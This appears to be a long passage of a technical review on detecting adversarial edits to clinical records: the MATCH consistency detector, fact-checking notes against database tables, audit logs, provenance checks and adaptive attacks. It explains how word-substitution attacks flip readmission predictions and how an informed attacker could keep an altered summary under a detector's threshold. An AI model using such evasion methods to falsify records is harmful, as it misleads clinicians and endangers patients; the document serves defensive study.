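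Requiring edits to match the tables can only reduce the number of edits available, so at a given word limit an attacker would succeed no more often than the published rates, and probably less often. But an attacker who controls the whole summary would have little reason to keep to a word limit. Someone with medical training could read the creatinine values first and write a new summary consistent with them, and these experiments don't measure how often that would work.

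## Can a detector notice that a note and the measurements disagree?

A consistency detector flags a record when its modalities disagree too much. In 2020, Wang and colleagues published the most direct test of this with notes and measurements. Their detector, MATCH, caught a little over 60 per cent of the most heavily altered discharge summaries but also flagged 20 to 30 per cent of the unaltered ones. MATCH performed well above chance, but it produced far too many false alarms for a hospital to review. Newer detectors for heart tracings and chest X-ray reports make fewer errors, though their developers tested them on mismatched records and not on deliberate attacks.

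### How MATCH works

Wang and colleagues designed MATCH on the assumption that the attacker has altered the discharge summary but not the measurements. They train every part of it on unaltered records only.

They start with two separate models that both predict readmission within thirty days. ClinicalBERT reads the summary. The other model reads the 90 vital signs and laboratory values that appear most often in the patients' records, over the last 120 hours before discharge. Its LSTM layers run through the series in both directions, and a convolutional layer then picks out short patterns. For stays longer than 120 hours, the researchers drop the earlier part, and for shorter stays they repeat the last values. If the invented patient stayed 96 hours, her final creatinine of 2.6 mg/dL would be repeated for the remaining 24.

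MATCH doesn't compare the two predictions. It takes the features from the last layer before each model's output, which is a longer list of numbers that the model is about to turn into a prediction. The two lists aren't comparable as they stand, because the fifth number in one has nothing to do with the fifth number in the other. So each modality also gets a small network called a projector, which maps its features into a shared space. Training adjusts the two projectors to

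*minimise MSE(p₁(F₁(m₁)) − p₂(F₂(m₂)))*

where *m₁* is the summary and *m₂* the measurements of the same patient, *F* extracts the features, *p* is the projector, and MSE is the average of the squared differences. After training, the summary and measurements of an ordinary patient should land close together. MATCH flags a record if they don't:

*‖p₁(F₁(m₁)) − p₂(F₂(m₂))‖₂ > δ*

The left side is the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points.

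Suppose the shared space has only two dimensions. The invented patient's true summary lands at (0.8, 0.3) and her measurements at (0.7, 0.4), a distance of 0.14. An altered summary lands at (0.2, 0.1), which is 0.58 from the measurements. With δ at 0.4, MATCH passes the true record and flags the altered one. Wang and colleagues set δ by choosing what share of unaltered records should pass. If 80 per cent pass, the detector wrongly flags the other 20 per cent, which is its false alarm rate.

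*Using multimodal model consistency to detect adversarial attacks* (Molloy, Park and colleagues, 2021), a patent application for the same method, proposes discarding the suspect input and predicting without it. Discarding the summary is sensible only if the summary is the false input. The distance between the two inputs is the same in either direction, so it can't show which one was falsified. A falsified creatinine series could raise the same flag, and discarding the summary would then leave the model with only false data. With three or more modalities, an odd-one-out network can try to identify the altered one, but with two, someone has to decide in advance which to trust.

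### Results on altered discharge summaries

Wang and colleagues tested MATCH on the two attacks they had used against ClinicalBERT: Text-FGM, which substitutes real words, and DeepWordBug, which misspells them. When the attacks could change up to 16 per cent of the words, MATCH detected more than 60 per cent of the Text-FGM summaries at a false alarm rate of 20 per cent. Detecting the same share of DeepWordBug summaries raised the false alarm rate to 30 per cent.

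Detection got worse as the attacks changed fewer words. This is a problem because an attacker who wants to go unnoticed would change as few words as possible, and Text-FGM succeeded almost 80 per cent of the time when limited to changing 8 per cent of the words.

Adding a spelling checker greatly improved detection of DeepWordBug's changes. The researchers first rejected summaries with too many misspellings, then ran MATCH on the rest. Together, the two steps caught close to 100 per cent of the altered summaries with almost no false alarms. The spelling checker probably accounts for most of this result, given how poorly MATCH did alone, but the checker is little use against Text-FGM.

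The researchers also compared MATCH with adversarial training, in which a model trains on altered examples labelled with the correct answer. Adversarial training produces predictions and MATCH produces flags, so they needed a way to turn flags into predictions. They reversed the prediction for every flagged summary, from "will return" to "won't return" or the other way round. ClinicalBERT's accuracy on unaltered summaries was 0.672, and these are the accuracies under Text-FGM:

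| Limit on changed words | No defence | MATCH | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.483 | 0.522 | 0.471 |
| 8% | 0.450 | 0.523 | 0.464 |
| 16% | 0.407 | 0.525 | 0.435 |

MATCH does better than adversarial training at all three limits, but a score of 0.525 is barely better than chance. The comparison also favors any method that reverses predictions, because the undefended model was wrong more often than right. Reversing every prediction without looking at the measurements would have scored 0.517, 0.550 and 0.593, which is better than MATCH at the two higher limits.

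Such a rule would do terribly on unaltered summaries, and reversing flagged predictions would also lower accuracy on them, though by less. Wang and colleagues don't report MATCH's accuracy on unaltered summaries, but it's easy to estimate. If the false alarm rate is 20 per cent and flagged predictions are right as often as the others, accuracy falls from 0.672 to 0.8 × 0.672 + 0.2 × 0.328 = 0.60. A hospital with few attacks would therefore lose about seven points of accuracy overall, because nearly all its records would be unaltered. It would do better to send flagged records to a person, in which case the detection and false alarm rates matter much more than the accuracy table.

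### What the distance measures

The distance that MATCH measures may compare how risky the patient looks in each modality, whatever the facts behind the risk. Both sets of features come from models trained to predict readmission, and from the layer where little besides that prediction matters. MATCH therefore probably doesn't detect factual contradictions, such as a summary that describes normal kidneys beside a creatinine of 2.6.

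These two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose someone adds to the invented patient's summary that her kidney function stayed normal and that she lives alone and has missed appointments. The kidney claim contradicts her measurements, but the other details raise her apparent risk again, so the two points could end up close together and MATCH would pass the record. Conversely, MATCH might well flag an honest summary of a patient with stable measurements who lives alone and has stopped taking her drugs. Nothing in that summary is false or contradictory, but the note suggests a high risk and the measurements a low one.

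The example in the patent application fits this reading. The attacker changes "today" to "tonight" in the summary, which flips the prediction, and comparing the summary with the measurements exposes the change. But no vital sign or blood test can contradict the word "tonight". If MATCH catches this edit, it is because the edit changed ClinicalBERT's features. That is an advantage over checking facts, which can't catch a harmless rewording.

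But if MATCH flags a summary because its features have moved, it isn't clear that the measurements help detect alterations. Altered wording could push ClinicalBERT's features into a region where no ordinary summary falls, far from every patient's measurements. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, found this problem in an early version of their own test, where a model that read only the report scored well at detecting errors inserted into the text. The test of MATCH has the same design, comparing altered summaries with unaltered ones. A simple control would be to pair each altered summary with a different patient's measurements. If MATCH still caught as many, the measurements would be contributing little. Wang and colleagues report no such control.

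The training formula as printed also never rewards the projectors for keeping different patients apart, which a detector needs. It measures only the difference between two projections, so halving every number the projectors output cuts the error to a quarter, and mapping every patient to the same point cuts it to zero. All distances are then zero, and no value of δ can separate altered from unaltered summaries. MATCH did separate them to some extent, so training must have stopped short of this solution or included something that the formula leaves out.

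The measurement model is also weak, with an area under the curve of only 0.65, compared with 0.768 for ClinicalBERT. Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because MATCH uses only the model's features and the two models perform comparably. But the measurement model was trained only to predict readmission, and it learned little about that, so its features are probably of little use for checking the summary, even though a poor predictor can in principle have good features. Two models this imperfect will also often disagree about an unaltered record, which may explain much of the high false alarm rate.

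### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false alarm rate of 20 per cent sounds tolerable until one asks how many of the flags are real. Nobody knows how often people alter clinical records to mislead a model. Suppose it happens to 1 record in 1,000, which is probably generous. Out of 100,000 records, 100 are altered and 99,900 are not. With MATCH's figures for Text-FGM:

- the detector catches 60 of the 100 altered records
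- it also flags 20 per cent of the 99,900 others, which is 19,980

Only 60 of the 20,040 flags are real attacks, or 0.3 per cent. A reviewer would go through about 334 flagged records to find one. In general,

*share of flags that are real = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·a)*

where *r* is the share of records that are altered, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate.

At these rates, a hospital that discharges 100 patients a day would review about 20 records a day and find one altered record every 17 days. Reviewers who see hundreds of unaltered records in a row will probably stop reading them closely, so they might miss the altered one.

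The share of flags that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate. At the original attack rate, cutting false alarms to 1 per cent would raise the share to about 6 per cent, and cutting them to about 0.06 per cent would raise it to half. If attacks were ten times as common, the share would still be only about 3 per cent. Raising detection from 60 to 100 per cent would only take the share from 0.3 to 0.5 per cent.

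Detectors that use only text have reached lower false alarm rates, though outside medicine. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) tests a detector of word-substitution attacks on film reviews. At false alarm rates of 1 and 5 per cent, the detector caught between 33.6 and 90.0 per cent of the altered reviews in one collection and between 31.7 and 67.2 per cent in another, depending on the attack and the rate. It might do worse on clinical notes, which are full of rare terms and abbreviations, but it would still have been a stronger baseline for MATCH than a spelling checker.

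Some false alarms will still be useful because they point to honest discrepancies, meaning disagreements that arise from ordinary documentation. A hospital may want to correct a wrong drug list even if no attacker caused the error. But if MATCH compares risk rather than facts, many of its flags will point to records with nothing to correct.

### Records with only one modality

A consistency detector can't run unless the record has both modalities it compares. *MoE-Health* (Wang and Yang, 2025) reports which modalities were available for 31,088 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV. Every admission had structured data, but 23.5 per cent had no notes and 60.7 per cent had no chest X-rays. Only 37.4 per cent had all three.

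A detector that compares notes with measurements could therefore have checked about three quarters of these admissions, and one that compares notes with X-rays could have checked little more than a third. Some of the gaps may come from how the research database was put together, and a hospital's own system could be more complete. Still, an attacker could evade a defence that covers three quarters of patients by picking a patient from the other quarter.

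Both modalities also have to describe the patient at about the same time. In *Loud or Silent?*, Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) matched ultrasound scans of the heart with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They found 6,324 scans in MIMIC-IV from patients who also had an ECG, but only 1,678 of those scans had an ECG within 24 hours. Notes and measurements from one hospital stay are usually closer together than that. For most pairs that involve a scan, timing may well be a bigger constraint than whether both kinds of data exist.

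### A detector for mismatched ECG text

The later work closest to MATCH is *SHIFT-M3* (Khan and Siddique, 2026), which looks for accidental mix-ups by checking whether two texts in an ECG record belong to the same patient. One text is a short clinical report, and the other is a longer interpretation that GPT-4o wrote from that report and the ECG's measurements. The dataset has 784,680 records. *SHIFT-M3* compares two texts rather than notes with tables, but its method is similar to MATCH's. It encodes each text, maps both into a shared space, and flags the record if they lie far apart.

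The main difference is in the training. Alongside other terms, the loss includes

*d(matching pair)² + max(0, m − d(closest mismatched pair))²*

where *d* is the distance and *m* is a chosen margin. The first term pulls the two texts of one record together, as MATCH does. The second pushes each interpretation away from the most similar report of another record, until they are at least *m* apart. If the network mapped everything to one point, the second term would stay at *m*², so collapsing no longer pays. When Khan and Siddique removed both terms, the detection rate for swapped reports fell from 97.6 to 34.3 per cent.

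Features not trained for the comparison detect mismatches poorly. The researchers encoded both texts with an off-the-shelf clinical BERT model and used the distance between them to detect swapped reports. The area under the curve was 0.555, close to guessing.

These are the shares of pairs that the trained detector flagged, with the threshold set so that it flags 5 per cent of correct pairs:

| Pair | Flagged (%) |
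|---|---|
| Report from another patient | 97.6 |
| Report from another patient, both normal or both abnormal | 97.7 |
| Second half of the interpretation from another patient | 73.7 |
| The same, with the words that both texts share masked | 31.5 |
| Same patient, different visit | 87.0 |

The results in the first two rows look far better than those for MATCH, but the task is much easier. Swapping a whole report changes nearly everything in it, and counting shared words is enough to catch 84.4 per cent of the swaps. Detection drops when only half the interpretation is false, and drops much further when the detector can't rely on shared words. An attacker who changes one sentence alters less than any of these tests did.

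The last row is the most worrying for hospitals. A patient's heart can change between visits, so an old interpretation beside a new report may be genuine, but the detector flags such pairs nearly as often as it flags swaps between patients. Changing the threshold barely helps. When the detector is set to flag only 1 per cent of correct pairs, it still flags 77.2 per cent of the pairs from different visits. A hospital that compared data from different days to get round the timing problem would risk many similar alarms.

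### Detectors for X-ray reports

Cheng and colleagues built a detector that compares a chest X-ray report with the image one finding at a time. An image classifier gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of nine findings, such as fluid around the lungs (effusion) or an enlarged heart. A small language model, trained on 1,816 examples, then reads the report and the nine scores. The report should state any finding that scores above 0.6 and none that scores below 0.2. If the report says "no effusion" and the effusion score is high, the detector flags the record and names the effusion. MATCH gives only a distance, so a reviewer can't tell from it which part of the record to check.

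Their final test fixes the flaw in the early version. It uses groups of four pairs, made from two real reports and two real sets of scores from other patients. One report states a finding and the other doesn't, and one set of scores is high for that finding while the other is low. Pairing each report with each set of scores gives two pairs that agree and two that disagree. Each report and each set of scores appears in one pair that agrees and one that disagrees, so a detector that reads only the reports or only the scores gets exactly half of the pairs right.

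On 131 such groups, the detector classified 98.5 per cent of pairs correctly, against 80.5 per cent for a program that looks for keywords and negations. It flagged 97.7 per cent of the disagreeing pairs and 0.6 per cent of the agreeing ones. At these rates, if 1 record in 1,000 were altered, about 14 per cent of the detector's flags would be correct, compared with 0.3 per cent for MATCH.

A hospital should not expect this accuracy. The researchers left out scores between 0.2 and 0.6 for the finding under test, the range where an image is hard to read. Software assigned the correct answers, and most groups concern two of the nine findings. On a second set that included reports with less clear wording, accuracy fell to 93.4 per cent. The test also takes the classifier's scores as given, so it counts a flag as correct even when the classifier has misread the X-ray. A pixel-level attack that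 changed the scores might well produce a visible conflict with an honest report, but this is a guess because nobody attacked the system.

*Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) checks reports written by software. It compares each finding, and its reported location in the lung, with the image. The method's scores for whole reports agreed almost perfectly with scores based on the correct answers. However, it looks for errors that report generators make by accident, and a deliberate falsification may not resemble them.

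### General-purpose models as detectors

A hospital that gives the whole record to a strong vision-language model may still miss a mismatch, because current models tend to explain mismatches away. In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired 40 real chest X-rays with synthetic photographs of the patient's skin, hands or face. Half the photographs showed a sign of the disease that the X-ray suggested, and the other half showed something harmless that looked similar, such as acne in place of chickenpox.

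The models described each harmless photograph alone and then with the X-ray. The table shows how often they reported a significant abnormality that wasn't in the photograph.

| Model | Photograph alone (%) | With the mismatched X-ray (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0 | 45.0 |

The new errors tended to fit the X-ray. GPT-6 Astra correctly described pale-yellow nail polish when it saw only the photograph. When it also saw an X-ray with fluid around both lungs, it described thickened, discoloured nails, which together with the fluid suggest a rare disease called yellow nail syndrome. The estimates are rough, with 40 photographs per model, and the rise for Gemini alone could be chance.

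The task was to describe the images and discuss what they suggest, not to look for disagreement, and a person can have both acne and pneumonia. But explicitly asking a model to look for contradictions doesn't reliably help. When Chiu and colleagues tested false labels on medical images, their prompt included a step to check for contradictions between the image and the record, yet many models still followed the false label. *MedObvious* (2026) tested whether vision-language models notice much cruder problems, such as an image of the wrong body part, and found that the models were far from reliable and differed widely.

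The models made fewer errors on the harmless photographs when they saw them alone, so a detector should probably extract the findings from each modality separately and only then compare them. Cheng and colleagues similarly keep the image away from the language model. Outside medicine, Yeon, Ha and colleagues, in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, also compare a model's prediction from the text alone with its prediction from the image alone, and treat a conflict as a sign of manipulation. However, all three models missed fewer real abnormalities in the photographs when they also saw matching X-rays, so a detector that reads each part separately will sometimes miss a finding in an unaltered record and report a conflict that isn't there.

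## Can a note be checked fact by fact against the tables?

A note can be checked fact by fact against the tables to some extent. A 2026 system correctly judged about three quarters of the checkable statements in a set of intensive-care notes. But ordinary discharge summaries in the same set contained dozens of statements that didn't match the tables, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of an attack.

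MATCH gives only a distance, whereas a fact checker extracts each statement from the note, finds the matching table entries, and checks whether they support it. If someone changed the invented patient's summary to "Kidney function stayed normal", a good checker would show that sentence beside her rising creatinine values, so a reviewer would know what to look at.

The main evidence comes from real notes and tables that nobody attacked. Some of the later evidence comes from imaging reports, dental records and heart monitors.

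### EHRCon and CheckEHR

In *EHRCon*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared 105 MIMIC-III notes with 13 database tables by hand. They checked 4,101 entities, meaning items in a note that a table could also contain, such as a white cell count of 10.0 or the start of an antibiotic. Of these, 1,168 didn't match. The annotators called them "inconsistent" rather than "false" because the error could be in either the note or the table.

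The same team built CheckEHR, which uses a language model to rewrite a note's statements as table rows and then write a database query for each one. With GPT-3.5, CheckEHR judged 61 per cent of the entities correctly, compared with 10 per cent when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to do the whole check directly.

Most of the difficulty lay in the steps before CheckEHR compared the notes with the tables. On a quarter of the test set, its recall was 76 per cent when the researchers supplied the correct entities, and 93 per cent when they also supplied the correct time information, tables and rows.

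### Mismatches in EHR-ReasonCon

EHRCon left out loose descriptions such as "BP was stable". EHR-ReasonCon, the same team's 2026 benchmark, includes them and also uses 105 MIMIC-III notes. Two annotators labelled each note independently and agreed on the label for 89 per cent of the entities they both found.

| Note type | Notes | Entities | Inconsistent | Share inconsistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
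| Discharge summaries | 38 | 3,497 | 1,456 | 42 |
| Physician notes | 33 | 2,841 | 453 | 16 |
| Nursing notes | 34 | 1,704 | 286 | 17 |
| All | 105 | 8,042 | 2,195 | 27 |

"Inconsistent" here means the tables don't fully support the statement. About 51 per cent of the mismatches were conflicts with a table entry, and the other 49 per cent had no matching entry. Missing entries were more common in nursing notes (57.5 per cent), since tables often don't record what nurses observe at the bedside.

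Many of the conflicts are probably minor. In 82 per cent of the inconsistent entities, only one field was wrong, and about half of the field errors concerned time. In EHRCon, more than half of the time errors were differences of one hour, which Kwon and colleagues suspect came from the record software. Preparing MIMIC-III for release, which included shifting dates to protect patients' privacy, may also have introduced some mismatches that are not in the hospital's own records.

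A security check should distinguish statements that conflict with the record from statements that have no matching entry. EHR-ReasonCon's rules give the same label to a false statement that the invented patient's kidneys were normal and a true examination finding that nobody entered in a table. *VeriFact* (2025), which checks AI-written clinical text against a patient's record, has separate labels for statements the record doesn't support and statements it doesn't address. Liu and colleagues use similar labels in their study of AI-written notes and also count certainty as part of a claim. If the reference text states a diagnosis outright and the claim only raises it as a possibility, their checker should label the claim "contradicted".

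### How EHR-Inspector checks a note

EHR-Inspector is a system that Kwon and colleagues modelled on the annotators' own procedure. A language model carries out each step.

The system first splits the note into passages that each cover one topic, and works out the dates. The invented patient's summary gives the day her drugs stopped as "day 3". The system converts this into a calendar date, even if the admission date is in a different passage.

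The model then looks for entities in two passes. The first uses a list of the items in this patient's tables. The second searches a catalogue of more than 14,000 items, arranged in 13 groups. The second pass matters more for security, because an invented treatment has no entry in the patient's tables, so the first pass would miss it.

The model then sorts the entities into past, current and planned, and keeps only the current ones because the tables mostly cover the current stay. In a test on 22 notes, removing this filter raised recall from 77 to 80 per cent but lowered precision from 72 to 63 per cent.

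The filter also leaves gaps that an attacker could use. EHR-Inspector would discard "Repeat kidney function within a week" because it is a plan, and it would also discard "No follow-up needed" if an attacker substituted that. Deleted statements are another gap, because the system starts from what the note contains. Cheng and colleagues' detector for X-ray reports, which starts from the image as well as the report, has a separate label for omissions.

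In the last step, the model queries the tables. It can search for an item by wording or by meaning, retrieve values from a given period, and look for trends. To check "Ibuprofen and lisinopril stopped on day 3", it would look up the end dates of both prescriptions. It then labels each entity consistent or inconsistent.

### What the scores measure

These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, under the more lenient of two scoring methods:

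| Note type | EHR-Inspector recall (%) | EHR-Inspector precision (%) | CheckEHR recall (%) | CheckEHR precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 77.4 | 71.7 | 48.8 | 65.1 |
| Physician notes | 79.6 | 71.8 | 28.1 | 35.9 |
| Nursing notes | 72.5 | 71.6 | 38.1 | 64.5 |

Recall is the share of annotated entities that the system found and labelled correctly. Precision is the share of extracted entities that it labelled correctly. Both count every entity, including the 73 per cent that match the tables.

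This makes the scores hard to use for security. A program that found every entity and called them all consistent would score about 73 per cent on both measures without catching any mismatches. On physician notes it would score about 84 per cent, which is higher than EHR-Inspector's recall. No real program finds every entity, so EHR-Inspector's results are still a large improvement on CheckEHR's. But the scores don't measure what share of mismatches it catches or how often it flags a correct statement, so they can't be compared with MATCH's detection and false alarm rates.

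Under the lenient scoring, a second language model grades the answers and may accept a label that differs from the annotators' if the reasoning is plausible. In one example from its instructions, the system labels a statement about a slow heart rhythm consistent with the tables, and the answer counts as correct even though the annotators labelled the statement inconsistent. If an attacker had written that statement, the system would have missed it. Under the stricter scoring, recall was 65 to 73 per cent and precision was 63 to 66 per cent.

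The researchers also examined 100 errors from each of four language models. In every model, the most common error was to stop searching before it had enough evidence. Since a missing entry counts as inconsistent, a model that stopped early could easily mark a true statement as inconsistent. In another kind of error, a model found the table item "Heart Rate" but then searched for "HR" and got no results.

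Gemini 2.5 Flash checked a note in about three hours for $2.50, while human annotators needed about 12 hours. A hospital could afford to check every discharge summary at that price, if the results were useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and current ones would probably search more thoroughly.

EHR-ReasonCon contains no adversarial edits, so these results don't measure how well the system detects an attack. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) used deliberately altered records. A language model wrote summaries of real laboratory results from MIMIC-III, and the researchers then altered 15 or 50 per cent of the entries in copies of the tables. They changed values by 10 to 20 per cent, swapped labels and reversed the flags for abnormal results.

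However, they chose the entries at random and aimed to estimate how often summaries match their tables, not to catch attackers. Lowering the invented patient's last creatinine value by 10 per cent, from 2.6 to about 2.3, would hardly matter, whereas an attacker would look for an edit that changes the prediction.

### Medical history and imaging reports

Some contradictions depend on anatomy. Liang, Li and Jiang, in *FAMDR*, describe a patient whose right lower lung lobe had been surgically removed. Later imaging reports suggested possible nodules in the missing lobe. Their system compares chest X-rays with health records and marks the image region and the phrase that conflict.

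The system detected contradictions with an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for the best of 18 other models. It scored 0.59 against 0.45 at locating them, measured by the overlap between the marked region and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. All the data came from one American institution, and the researchers tested no attacks. Like MATCH, the system compares learned features, but it also shows the reviewer where the conflict is.

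Written rules can cover some of the same cases. *RadMatch* (2026), a method for scoring radiology reports, counts "gallbladder with sludge" as a contradiction if the reference report notes that the gallbladder was removed. Its rules also list the organs that particular operations remove. A contradiction like this is stronger evidence of a real error than a drug time that is off by an hour, because a charting delay can't explain it.

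It still doesn't show which source is wrong. In another of Liang and colleagues' cases, an X-ray seemed to show a lung mass, but the patient's record mentioned breast implants, which explained the shadow. The system's final weighting was 65 per cent for the record and 35 per cent for the image. That was right for this patient, but if someone added a false report of implant surgery to another patient's history, the same weighting might cause the system to miss a real tumour.

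Surgical histories also contain honest errors. *Identifying Information Gaps in Electronic Health Records by Using Natural Language Processing* checked the gynaecological surgery records of 3,340 women and found inconsistent or inaccurate information for 4.3 per cent of the women. In 74 cases, the record listed an operation that turned out not to have happened.

### Why a contradiction is weak evidence of an attack

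The average discharge summary in EHR-ReasonCon has 92 checkable entities, of which 38 are inconsistent. About half of these conflict with a table entry. If an attacker adds one false statement, the count rises from 38 to 39. A perfect fact checker that flagged every summary with a conflict would flag nearly every summary, and when attacks are rare, almost all of those flags would be false alarms.

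Honest discrepancies are common in other kinds of record too:

- *Can dental EHR data support a learning health system?* found that coded diagnoses and diagnoses in notes each matched the experts' judgement only about half the time.
- In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software that read the images disagreed with the written reports in 20.1 per cent of cases at one centre and 24.6 per cent at another.
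- *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* compared a primary-care system with a hospital system in Madrid and found that their allergy records agreed less often than chance would predict.

Some of the X-ray disagreements must be the software's own mistakes, since *RADAR* (2026) puts the rate of discrepancies in routine radiology reports at about 3 to 5 per cent. A hospital using such software to find altered reports would still have to review every flag.

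Differences in detail can cause false alarms even when both texts are correct. Khan and Siddique's detector flagged a genuine pair of ECG texts because only one mentioned a slightly slow heartbeat, although both called the ECG normal.

### Edit logs and provenance

A hospital needs information from outside the note and the tables to tell attacks from honest discrepancies. One source is the edit log, which records who viewed or changed a record, when, and from where. According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, nearly all electronic record systems keep one, and it can help show whether someone changed a note or measurement after the system captured it.

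A log would help against late additions like those alleged in the Kaiser case. It would help less against a compromised dictation service, because the note would appear in the log as an ordinary new document.

Hospitals could also make better use of their existing logs. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that detection systems seldom use details that could help them detect suspicious access, such as the user's role, the time of access and the number of days since discharge.

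An intruder with enough access might alter the log as well. In *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for auditing clinical systems, each log entry contains a cryptographic hash of the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A privileged user could still cut off the end of the log, or replace the log together with the software that checks it. The framework therefore requires the hospital to publish the latest hash regularly to an outside witness.

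The provenance of a piece of data is where it came from and what has happened to it since. In *TwinGuard-Lite*, Chu and Islam (2026) compared a provenance check directly with a contradiction check. They tested a gateway that decides which new facts may enter a "digital twin", a lasting computer model of one patient. The genuine facts came from real intensive-care records, and the researchers generated the malicious ones, which made up about 1,090 of the 29,000 facts in each test run.

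The provenance check accepted diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results only from authorised sources. It stopped 59.9 per cent of the malicious facts and no genuine ones. The contradiction check stopped 2.8 per cent of the malicious facts and rejected about nine genuine facts per run. These two checks and a third, which made sure that each fact belonged to the right patient, together stopped 90.5 per cent of the malicious facts.

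The comparison favours the provenance check, though. The contradiction check covered only two pairs of conflicting drugs, and one of those pairs never came up. All its false alarms in the full system came from eight people whose genuine records contained both drugs in the other pair. The provenance check had no false alarms partly because the researchers assigned the source labels themselves, and it depends on those labels being accurate. When false facts from a document-retrieval system were labelled as coming from an authorised source, 92.9 per cent of them got through all three checks, whereas none had before.

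Provenance can, however, help a hospital decide which side of a contradiction to trust. If the log shows that the laboratory's analyser sent the example patient's creatinine values directly and that nobody has edited them since, they deserve more trust than a summary that passed through an outside dictation service. The hospital can also use provenance to find a measurement that a dishonest clinician did not write. But provenance can't show that a statement is true, because a false note that a doctor writes from their own account still has good provenance.

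### Relevance to the prediction

An attacker's edit has to change the model's output, but most unintentional discrepancies probably don't. A hospital could replace each statement that conflicts with the tables with the tables' version and run the prediction again. If the invented patient's summary gives the wrong hour for stopping ibuprofen, correcting it should barely change the prediction, but leaving out her kidney injury flipped it in the earlier worked example.

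Nobody appears to have tested checking notes against tables fact by fact. The nearest evidence comes from heart monitors that combine two signals, an ECG and a pulse sensor. In *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026), edits that changed or removed a single heartbeat suppressed only 2 to 17 per cent of the alarms, because the alarm rules use 5 or 17 beats. A filter for relevance could have ignored most of those edits. The benchmark also includes a classifier meant to tell attacks from equipment faults and genuine events. It identified attacks well, with an F1 score of 0.97, but recognised at most 2 of the 92 genuine events.

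A fact can be clinically important without being relevant to a model's prediction. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) presents a system that compares patients' statements with their records and grades each conflict by its potential for harm. The system gives little weight to a two-year-old drug list but full weight to an old allergy. A wrong allergy entry could kill the invented patient without changing her readmission estimate, so a hospital would want to correct it even if no one had attacked the model.

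The relevance test would also flag honest errors that affect the prediction, such as a diagnosis that a doctor copied from an old note. It can only rerun the prediction for statements that the fact checker has disputed, so it would miss an attack that only rewords the note.

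## Do consistency defences hold against an attacker who knows about them?

Nobody appears to have shown that a consistency defence for notes and tables holds against an attacker who knows about it. Outside medicine, one defence kept most of a car detector's accuracy under such attacks, but it had three modalities to compare, each nearly enough on its own to find the cars.

### Adaptive evaluation

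*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified, so the attacker can take the defence into account. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as freshly drawn random numbers, but it must be easy to replace and impossible to work out by using the system. The threshold of MATCH, the detector that compares discharge summaries with measurements, probably fails the second condition, because staff who see which summaries are flagged could gradually estimate the threshold.

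Adaptive tests are hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed thirteen published defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

The MATCH study reports no adaptive test. Its attacks altered the summary to mislead ClinicalBERT and ignored the distance between the summary and the measurements, whereas an adaptive attacker would attend to both. Write *s* for the disagreement score that the detector computes and δ for its threshold. That attacker's problem is to

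*maximise L(f(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ), y) subject to s(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) ≤ δ*

with the altered modality *xᵢ′* still inside the perturbation budget. The condition resembles the earlier one for a record that a human reviewer would accept, but the two can come apart. Software computes *s* from learned features, so a summary that plainly contradicts the creatinine values may still score low.

Every altered summary that meets the condition passes the detector, so the defence works only if none of them also flips the prediction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the invented patient's measurements were at (0.7, 0.4) and δ was 0.4. The altered summary at (0.2, 0.1) was too far away, but one at (0.4, 0.2) would be 0.36 away and would pass. If ClinicalBERT predicts "won't return" for that summary, MATCH misses the attack.

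Lowering δ leaves the attacker less room but flags more unaltered records, and MATCH already flags at least 20 per cent of those. MATCH might still work against an informed attacker, because an edit that must fool both the model and the detector is harder to find than one that must fool only the model. But its detection rate of about 60 per cent was measured against attackers who ignored the detector, and the rate against informed ones is probably lower.

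### The odd-one-out defence

Yang and Lin's team showed how badly ordinary fused models fail on kitchen videos, road scenes and film reviews. They also built a defence that adds two parts to a fused model, and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked.

The first is a small odd-one-out network, *o*. It takes the features *z₁* to *zₖ* that the encoders extract from the *k* modalities and outputs *k* + 1 probabilities. Output *i* is the probability that modality *i* is the altered one, and the last output is the probability that none is. Training minimises the average of

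*−log o(z)ₖ₊₁ − Σᵢ log o(zᵢ′, z₋ᵢ)ᵢ*

where *zᵢ′* stands for the features of an altered version of modality *i*. The first term is small when the network recognises an unaltered input. The others are small when it names the right modality each time. A probability of 0.9 on the right answer adds 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3.

The second part is a fusion layer with *k* + 1 small networks, *e₁* to *eₖ₊₁*. Network *eᵢ* combines every modality except *i*, and the last one combines them all. The layer then weights their outputs by the odd-one-out probabilities:

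*output = e₁(z) · o(z)₁ + … + eₖ₊₁(z) · o(z)ₖ₊₁*

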